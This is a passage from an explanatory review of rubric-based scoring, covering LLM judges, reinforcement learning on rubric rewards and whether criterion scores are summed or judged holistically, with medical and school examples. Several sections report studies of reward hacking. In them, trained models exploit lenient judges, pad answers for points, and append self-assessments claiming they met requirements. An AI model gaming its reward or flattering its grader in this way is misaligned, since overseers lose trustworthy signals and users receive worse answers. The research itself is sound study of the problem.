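| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra; Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro; Jev; Perplexity's Decider |
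| Bannò and colleagues | GPT-4.1; Qwen 2.5 72B; Llama 3.1 70B |
| Zhu | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; DeepSeek V4 Flash; GLM-4.7 Flash; Llama 4 Scout; Mistral Small 3.2; Nemotron 3 Nano |

Newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and the Claude Sonnet and Opus versions in the table. The evidence on shared errors is the most recent, from September and October 2026, but it doesn't cover the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence on halo all comes from older models.

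A newer model isn't necessarily closer to human standards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that changed versions between two exams could mistake the difference for a change in its students' writing. Sunkavalli found that a school could usually detect four of the five version changes in the study by rescoring the same 20 essays with the new version. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, would take about 100 essays.

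## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores?

Training on rubric scores usually makes a model's answers meet more of the listed criteria, and people often prefer the new answers. But they also tend to get longer, and qualities missing from the rubric can get worse. A more accurate judge gives less undeserved credit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

### How criteria become a reward

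Training needs a set of questions and a rubric for each one. The model writes several answers to a question, often 16, usually without seeing the rubric. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If a criterion describes a fault, an answer earns the points by avoiding that fault.

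Suppose the question is how to treat a small burn. The rubric gives 5 points for cooling it under running water, 3 for covering it with a clean dressing and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor.

| Answer | Water (5) | Dressing (3) | Doctor (2) | Reward | Compared with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | .7 | +0.34 |
| B | Yes | No | No | .5 | −0.34 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.37 |
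| D | No | No | Yes | .2 | −1.37 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's average (.6), divided by the group's standard deviation (.29). Training makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely, then moves on to other questions.

Suppose answer C also recommends putting butter on the burn. That is bad advice, but no criterion covers it, so C still gets the full reward. Training then makes the model more likely to recommend butter, along with everything else in the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can also miss an important criterion and make up the points on easier ones.

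### Evidence that rubric rewards help

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a variant of this loop in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a large model write checklists for 130,000 real user requests and score pairs of answers on every item. They then trained a model to imitate the better answer in each pair and avoid the worse one. The model improved on all five benchmarks in the study. Its score on InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, rose from 78.1 to 84.1.

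When the same judge gave each answer one overall score without a checklist, training on those scores left the model slightly worse than before on all three benchmarks of instruction-following. This is a fairly direct comparison of analytic and holistic scoring, although the checklist version also used small programs to check requirements such as keywords. The comparison also favours checklists somewhat, because these benchmarks also count the requirements an answer meets. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers on overall quality, checklist training raised the model's win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%, while training on a specialised reward model raised it to 44.8%.

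Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also found that on every benchmark they used, training on human-written rubrics beat training on a judge's overall scores. Adding new criteria during training, as the model's answers changed, helped further.

People have also preferred rubric-trained models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three professional annotators preferred a rubric-trained writing model 70.5% of the time. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind check of 100 science questions, in which the annotator preferred the trained model 72 times and the original 6 times.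 But the annotator saw the rubric's headings and a reference answer while choosing, so this check provides little evidence about qualities outside the rubric.

Some gains also appear on tests that don't use a rubric. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a model on rubrics drawn from scientific documents and found that it improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and improved less on two mathematics tests. This is good evidence that rubric training can teach general skills.

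Two of these teams first had to deal with side effects. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to meet any given criterion and LLM judges tend to favour length. They set a strict length limit. The experts who preferred the trained model's plans were therefore judging the combined effect of the rubric and the length limit.

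### When the judge gives credit too easily

Teaching to the test in schools suggests that training a model on rubric scores will improve the qualities the rubric lists more than those it omits. It also suggests that graders may apply the listed criteria poorly, as when the Texas example papers received full credit for unsupported claims.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In separate runs, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions. The training judge was either the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

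Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise could have happened even if the model wasn't learning to exploit the weak judge, because the judge's ordinary mistakes will make up a larger share of the new credits as real improvements run out. Stronger evidence of exploitation is that GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model.

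The model trained with the weak judge still ended up better than it started. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from .214 to .293 and then fell to .277. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at .316.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or only the right topic. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions. Splitting criteria that ask for two things might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

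The word "undeserved" assumes that the panel is right. The researchers compared the graders with medical experts on other answers, using an accuracy index that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, so they were only about as close to the experts as the stronger judge. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the estimates more cautious, but it can't remove mistakes that all three panel members share.

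*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by adding known biases to a judge. The model learned to exploit them, which shows that bias in the judge is enough to cause reward hacking.

A model can exploit a judge by telling it that the work is good. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how often models ended their answers with a summary or a self-assessment. The original model did so in 10 of 541 answers. After training with one rubric-based reward, it did so in 133, and 56 of those claimed to have met the requirements. The trained model also failed 63% of the requirements about capital letters, often because of text it added around the answer. Another rubric-based reward produced almost none of these claims, so the behavior seems to depend on the judge.

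### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a model trained with a strong judge could do well on the rubric and still give worse answers. They compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the untrained model. Three leading models graded the answers. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it.

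| Quality, scored 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became nearly three times as long.

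The loss of overall quality was more than twice as large with the weak judge as with the strong one. The trained model came closest to matching the untrained one on science questions with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons.

The decline was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where rubric-free graders preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller decline to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the model never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free graders didn't see them. It seems likelier that the decline was smaller because answers to these questions became only two-thirds longer.

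### Are rubric-free judges a sound standard?

The name "rubric-free" is slightly misleading. The graders had no rubric for the particular question, but they were instructed to score the five qualities in the table before giving an overall score. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. The graders were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

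The factual correctness scale counted false claims, so a long answer could score lower than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims were true. This seems to have happened to some extent, since answers to a question that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but hardly differed in the proportion of claims that were false. Counting errors is still reasonable in medicine, where one false claim can do harm.

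The grader's instructions can reverse the result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained several versions of the same model and compared each with the untrained one. The grader preferred one of these versions on 21% of medical questions when it used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and on 89% when it used a different set. Ryu and colleagues didn't report the ordinary rubric-trained model's result under the second set, so we can't tell how much of the 78.4% depends on the wording of the instructions.

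Some evidence supports trusting overall comparisons. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experienced lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers designed to be at three levels of quality. Comparing answers in pairs recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of .91, while rubric scores gave .15. LLM graders showed the same pattern. The difference was much smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the intended better answer 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. The researchers created the quality levels by changing the instructions to a model, so a lawyer who sincerely preferred a supposedly weaker answer would count as wrong.

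Rubric-free graders are therefore useful for finding problems that a rubric misses, but a win rate from one set of instructions isn't enough to show which model is better. For the medical model, the next step would be to have doctors compare the answers without seeing the rubric, and to check separately whether they preferred the shorter answer.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same criteria within a step, so the rewards remained comparable. Because the criteria vary between steps, a habit that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, earns points only some of the time. Neal similarly recommended less predictable test questions for schools.

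The table gives a stronger judge's scores for a model with 8 billion parameters, on benchmarks that weren't part of its training:

| Questions and training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The gains varied at smaller model sizes, and one medical run didn't improve. Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

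Stopping training early may matter more than hiding criteria. The ordinary science run scored 67.5 at its best, about ten points above the late average with half the criteria hidden. But a developer has to know when to stop, and using the stronger judge to find out cost about 20 times as much as using the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a signal that doesn't need another judge. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

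Random hiding works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

The stronger judge also used rubrics, so the experiment shows better performance only on the listed criteria. In the burn example, hiding the criterion about dressings would not make the model less likely to recommend butter.

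### Rewarding precision

Ryu and colleagues changed what the reward measures. An ordinary rubric reward measures coverage, the share of wanted content that an answer includes. They added precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

An answer that covers 90% of the rubric but in which 20% of the sentences are necessary scores .33, while an answer with 60% on both measures scores .60. To decide which sentences are necessary, the method gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third of a unit. A sentence with too little total credit counts as unnecessary.

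| Training on medical questions | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the untrained model | Length compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| One overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Precision and coverage | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

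The ordinary reward did even worse here than in the earlier study, although both teams used the same model, rubrics and grading instructions. The new reward kept most of the gain in coverage without the extra length. On science questions, a version that weighted coverage slightly more raised the preference rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

These preference rates probably overstate the benefit of the new reward, because the graders were told to value conciseness and correctness, which the reward trains directly. Studies of students have the same weakness when they measure improvement with the rubric the students were given. But with the second set of instructions, the grader preferred the new model to the untrained one even more often, on 84.8% of questions.

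Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims, hardly helped. A yes/no verdict may be too coarse, because once an answer has lost the points for padding, more padding doesn't lower its score further. The precision score, by contrast, falls with every unnecessary sentence.

The model trained on overall preferences did almost as well as the precision model in comparisons, but it covered less of the rubric. A holistic reward can therefore also prevent padding, at least when its instructions mention necessity and correctness, as they did here.

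### Measuring what a rubric leaves out

A developer can also check a rubric for gaps before training. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures construct underrepresentation with a score called representativeness. A panel lists the task's objectives and gives each a weight. The score compares those weights with the share of the rubric's points that goes to each objective, and equals 1 when the two match exactly.

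If a task has two equally important objectives and the rubric gives all its points to one of them, representativeness is still .69, even though the rubric leaves out half the task.

Aich and colleagues also had the panel, which consisted of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, vote on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, criteria with more points tended to be those the panel considered less essential. Because one model played all five roles, these results may reflect a disagreement with that model more than a fault in the rubrics.

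The researchers tested their measures by damaging good rubrics in known ways. A simple statistical model using 17 measures identified the type of damage 75% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly. However, the statistical model could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer wouldn't have. Votes on individual criteria also did little to help detect deleted criteria, since every remaining criterion could still be essential.

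*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) instead uses legal experts' criteria as the standard. It finds that models can generate many of these criteria but have trouble choosing them from a large pool of candidates. This suggests having a lawyer choose from the whole pool, which is probably quicker than writing a rubric from scratch. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise argues for repairing faulty rubrics before training, and notes that developers can still hide criteria at random afterwards.

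### How well the comparison with schools holds

The medical results fit the main prediction from schools. Content listed in the rubric increased, qualities it didn't list got worse, and rubric scores were too favourable. The gains on science and mathematics tests show that training on a rubric can also improve abilities it doesn't list, as good teaching to a sound rubric might.

The causes are partly different. Teachers have limited lesson time, so skills the rubric doesn't list may simply get less practice. The medical model's conciseness and relevance fell well below their starting levels because adding material raised its reward and often made the answer less focused.

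The model also trained on thousands of rubrics, a different one for each question, without seeing any of them. It couldn't prepare for the particular criteria of a new question, but it could learn habits that earn points on many rubrics. After training, its answers met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but only 34% of the criteria for specific factual statements, up from 21%. Popham wanted criteria that would help students with many tasks, but one of the habits that carried over best here was advising people to see a doctor.

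Researchers can also rerun a model's training with one thing changed, which is rarely possible in a school. Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics gave too little weight to avoiding faults, but had only correlations to support this. When Ryu and colleagues increased that weight, the trained model's answers were just as long, and graders preferred them to the untrained model's only 8.5% of the time. So the imbalance in weights doesn't seem to explain the problem by itself.

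A more direct test would be to randomly divide each rubric in half, train the model on only one half, and score its answers on both. If scores on the unused half improved almost as much, the model would have learned something broader than the criteria it was trained on. The experiment would need a limit on answer length, because longer answers could meet more criteria in both halves without being better.

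## Should criterion scores be added up or weighed as a whole?

Adding up criterion scores works well when strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. For student and job applicants, a simple formula usually predicts success better than an expert's overall impression of the same information. But when researchers trained a language model on summed rubric scores for medical questions, it learned to collect points for minor details and often failed to give the main advice clearly.

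### Two separate choices

The words "analytic" and "holistic" each cover two choices: whether to judge the parts of the work separately, and whether a formula or a person combines those judgements. An ordinary analytic rubric has separate judgements and a formula, while an ordinary holistic rubric has neither. Mixtures are common. The teachers in Jönsson and Balan's study, for example, graded each assignment separately but chose the overall grade themselves. In a conference talk, Sadler described holistic assessment as an overall judgement that the assessor makes first and then explains using the criteria, so the criteria don't determine the grade.

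A compensatory formula, such as addition, lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. A conjunctive formula requires the work to meet every criterion in a set. In holistic combination, a person or an LLM judge weighs all the criteria together without a fixed rule.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. The vital advice is to get medical help immediately, because a fever at that age can mean a serious infection. The rubric gives 5 points for this and 2 points each for five minor things, such as feeding the baby often and checking the temperature again. Answer A covers all five minor things but doesn't mention getting help. Answer B says only to get help now.

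| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory: add the points | 10 out of 15 | 5 out of 15 |
| Conjunctive: meet all six criteria | Fail | Fail |
| Mixed: require the vital advice, then add the points | 0 | 5 out of 15 |
| Holistic: the rater decides | Low, if the rater notices what is missing | Probably high |

When scores are added up, B can beat A only if the vital advice is worth more points than all the other criteria combined. This is possible with six criteria but awkward with thirty.

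A strict conjunctive rule avoids this problem but is very sensitive to rater errors. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a perfect answer passes all six criteria only 74% of the time. With thirty criteria, it passes 21% of the time. When scores are added up, one wrong verdict lowers the total by only a few points.

### Simple sums and expert judgement

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same kinds of information. In one study, the sum combined graduate students' test scores, their college grades and how selective their college was. The table gives correlations with what actually happened:

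| What people tried to predict | Average human judge | Sum with random weights | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | .28 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 |
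| Values that a formula assigned to ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 |

The random weights all had the right sign, so a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. It is still striking that they matched or beat the human judges in every study. The figure of .19 is very uncertain because it comes from only 23 students, but the other comparisons don't depend on it.

Exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same scores usually rank people similarly. If two scores are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first score twice correlates at .80 with a total that counts the second score twice. If the scores correlate at .5, as many essay criteria do, the two totals correlate at .93.

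Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical combination of the features they had coded did.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. Formulas predicted both job performance (average correlation .44 against .28) and students' grades (.58 against .48) better than experts did. There was almost no gap for other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree (.47 against .46), though the figure for experts came from only 161 students. In one sample of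 38 students, the faculty clearly did better than the formula.

In many of these studies the experts did worse than the formula even though they had more information. Kuncel and colleagues point to inconsistency as one cause. An interviewer may give a lot of weight to past achievements for one candidate and to personality for the next, and such adjustments usually add more error than insight. Inconsistency is also why a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements tends to predict better than the expert.

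Experiments on ratings of quality are closer to rubric scoring. In *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006), people at scientific conventions gave each talk either one overall rating or five ratings on separate criteria. In four of six sessions, raters agreed with each other more when they rated the criteria separately, and three of those differences were statistically significant. Agreement was also higher with separate ratings for posters, but not significantly. Averaging five ratings could account for some of this gain.

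Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to evaluate colleges and job applicants both by giving one overall rating and by rating separate features, which were then combined. The combined ratings followed the listed information more closely than the overall ratings did, but this is weak evidence of better judgement because it is almost bound to happen when people have rated each piece of information in turn. The combined ratings also matched people's own choices between pairs more closely when there were 10 colleges to compare, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give one overall rating. The researchers suspected that people like overall ratings because these leave room for appealing but illegitimate reasons.

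### Predicting success and judging quality

Teachers can't simply apply the results on prediction to essays. A student's later grades show whether a prediction was right, but as Sadler accepts, a judgement of an essay's quality has no such independent check.

Selection also differs from essay scoring in its inputs. In selection, the formula often uses test results that someone else has produced. In essay scoring, the rater who might combine the criteria badly also scores them, so halo can affect the formula's total as well. A rater who reads the whole essay may also notice a quality that isn't on the list. Selection experts had the same opportunity and rarely used it well, but a test score and a college record leave out most of what a person is like, while an examiner has the entire essay.

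Dawes's argument also requires what he calls conditional monotonicity, meaning that a higher score on each measure must predict a better outcome whatever the other scores are. The relationship doesn't have to be a straight line. The formula for the ellipses in his table multiplied their features together, yet an equally weighted sum still correlated at .97 with the true values. But addition can fail badly when more of something is good in one answer and bad in another. For instance, a third example helps an underdeveloped essay but may spoil a concise one. Similarly, advice on dressing a feverish baby is useful after the answer has told the parent to see a doctor, but without that instruction it may falsely reassure them.

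Sums also work best when criterion scores are positively correlated. In the example with two scores, if they correlated at −.5, the two weighted totals would correlate at only .50, so the choice of weights would matter a lot. Students' criterion scores are usually positively correlated, which limits the harm from letting one compensate for another, but a model trained on the sum can break this pattern by improving on whichever criteria are easiest.

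### What a criterion really counts for

If a rubric gives four criteria 25% each, they will rarely have equal influence on who comes out on top. A criterion's share of the variance in the total is

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i w_j\,\text{cov}_{ij}}{\text{variance of the total}}$$

where $w_i$ is the stated weight, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the scores on that criterion, and $\text{cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance between two criteria. A criterion therefore counts for more if its scores are more spread out or if it overlaps with other criteria. Suppose scores for ideas and organisation correlate at .8, and the other criteria are unrelated to them and to each other:

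| Criterion | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Share of variance in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 25% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Organisation | 25% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Originality | 25% | 1.0 | 21% |
| Spelling | 25% | 0.5 | 5% |

Scores for originality vary as much as scores for ideas, but originality has a little over half the influence because no other criterion overlaps with it. A rubric that splits one quality into several overlapping criteria will therefore give that quality extra weight, even if nobody intended this. The halo effect adds to this. If every student gets full marks for spelling, spelling has no effect on the ranking, though it can still help students reach a fixed pass mark.

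Dawes put all scores on a common scale before adding them, which gives every criterion the same spread. This is necessary when combining a test marked out of 800 with a grade average out of 4, but it doesn't remove the effect of overlap between criteria. It can also do harm if most of the small differences in spelling scores are rating errors, because stretching the scale magnifies those errors.

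*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran into this problem with LLM judges that give a graded score for how confident they are that an answer meets a criterion. Suppose a judge's scores for criterion A average 9 for answers that meet it and 1 for answers that don't, while its scores for criterion B average 6 and 4. The gaps are 8 and 2, so with equal weights, meeting A raises the total four times as much as meeting B.

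Fan and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every gap is the same size, and it made the rankings worse. They rescaled using the correct verdicts, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With the small judge Mistral-7B, the share of groups with every answer in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, because rescaling magnified the judge's errors on the criteria with small gaps.

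Limiting extreme scores worked better, raising the share to 77.2%. The method finds a typical low and high score for the current group of answers, then moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. A model trained on these limited scores averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the unlimited scores and 43.3 before training. But the researchers defined the right order by the number of criteria each answer met, so their ranking results can't show whether adding up scores is the right rule.

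Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the points with a model from educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The chance that an answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion is

$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

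where $\Phi$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, after allowing for the fact that most answers are near average. Two answers that earn the same points can therefore get different rewards if they meet different criteria.

This method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than ordinary addition with one model, but it made almost no difference with two others. Each result comes from a single training run. The clearest practical benefit was having fewer criteria to check. The method can choose the most informative criteria, and with half of them it did about as well as addition did with all of them. Between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict on every answer in a group, so in an ordinary sum they had no effect on which answers ranked higher.

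The method estimates how much a criterion reveals about overall quality, which is different from its importance. If nearly every answer includes advice that the parent get help, a criterion for that advice distinguishes between few answers, but omitting the advice can still be disastrous. The model also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality.

### One score for the whole list

LLM judges make it easy to keep the same criteria and change only whether a formula or the judge combines them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and science questions in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a formula added up the verdicts, weighting essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In implicit aggregation, the judge read all the criteria with their importance labels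 and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

The single score gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one. Gunjal and colleagues set these weights by hand, so different weights might have done better.

The rubric still helped when the judge gave a single overall score. On 1,000 medical questions, a model trained on these scores got 35.9% when the judge had a rubric and 23.9% when it didn't. Viswanathan and colleagues took their overall scores from a judge that hadn't seen the checklist, which helps explain why they found that checklists beat overall scores. Much of the benefit of a rubric may come from telling the judge what to look for, whether or not separate verdicts are added up. However, the medical benchmark was itself based on rubrics, which favours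 judges that use them.

### When minor points hide the main advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more thorough comparison. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and scored its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was how well the answers met a benchmark's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness was how well they met separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, which ask whether the answer makes the right decision for this person and states it clearly.

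They then kept the model and the criteria and changed how the criteria became a reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
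| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

With the summed reward, coverage rose but appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. One criterion was not to bury the advice to seek emergency care in a long answer.

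Grouping the same criteria and requiring all of them to hold recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the list as a whole recovered nearly 40%. Making the answers much shorter recovered almost nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on gaps in the rubrics, but here each change in scoring recovered a large part of the loss without changing the criteria.

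Tripling the weight of the critical criteria and removing points for formatting and duplicates didn't help either. Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little seems to apply here too, but here it is a drawback. When a rubric has about thirty criteria, a response can still earn plenty of easy points on the others even if a few count for more.

Before any training, the researchers also tested the rewards by editing answers to 300 medical questions. Under the summed reward, naming an extra item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An examiner could run the same check on an essay rubric by removing the main argument from a few good essays and seeing how far the totals fall.

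ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a condition that makes an answer fail that group outright. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the first group if it doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, whatever else it contains.

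But ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so an answer that failed to recognise the emergency but passed the other three groups would get 174 of 233 points, or 75%. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the ProRubric reward by 2.2 points on average, which is more than under the summed reward but still very little. One reason may be that many answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion couldn't lower their score on it any further. ProRubric's main advantage seems to be that it rewards padding less, since naming an extra item gained only 2.2 points.

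The results don't show that a conjunctive rule is better than holistic judgement. ProRubric was only 0.1 points ahead of the single score, well within the variation between training runs. A version that gave partial credit for each group did about as well, and so did one that put everything into a single group, though its coverage was slightly lower. ProRubric also involves some holistic judgement, because the judge gives one verdict on each group after reading its description. None of the better methods scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

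None of the alternatives brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's more often than the reverse, but GPT-5.6 Luna strongly preferred the untrained model's. Training a model to imitate good answers from the same dataset, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, but a larger model trained the same way lost 12 points on a set of difficult science questions.

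All the appropriateness scores come from an LLM judge. On a separate set of answers, its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts almost as closely as the doctors' verdicts matched each other (.62 versus .65 on an index of agreement). A second judge gave much lower scores but also ranked the summed reward worst of the three main methods. It scored ProRubric slightly below both the verbatim groups and the single score, which is another reason not to give much weight to the differences among them.

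Appropriateness also improved when every rubric included one general criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the summed reward and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the single score. Ryu and colleagues saw almost no gain from adding two general criteria. Weight may explain the difference, since the new criterion here was worth at least a fifth as much as all the original criteria together. It also requires nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria, so some of the gain comes from training the model on what it was tested on.

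### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other areas, using four general criteria for appropriateness. The criteria were whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material and was honest about uncertainty.

| Questions | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
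| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
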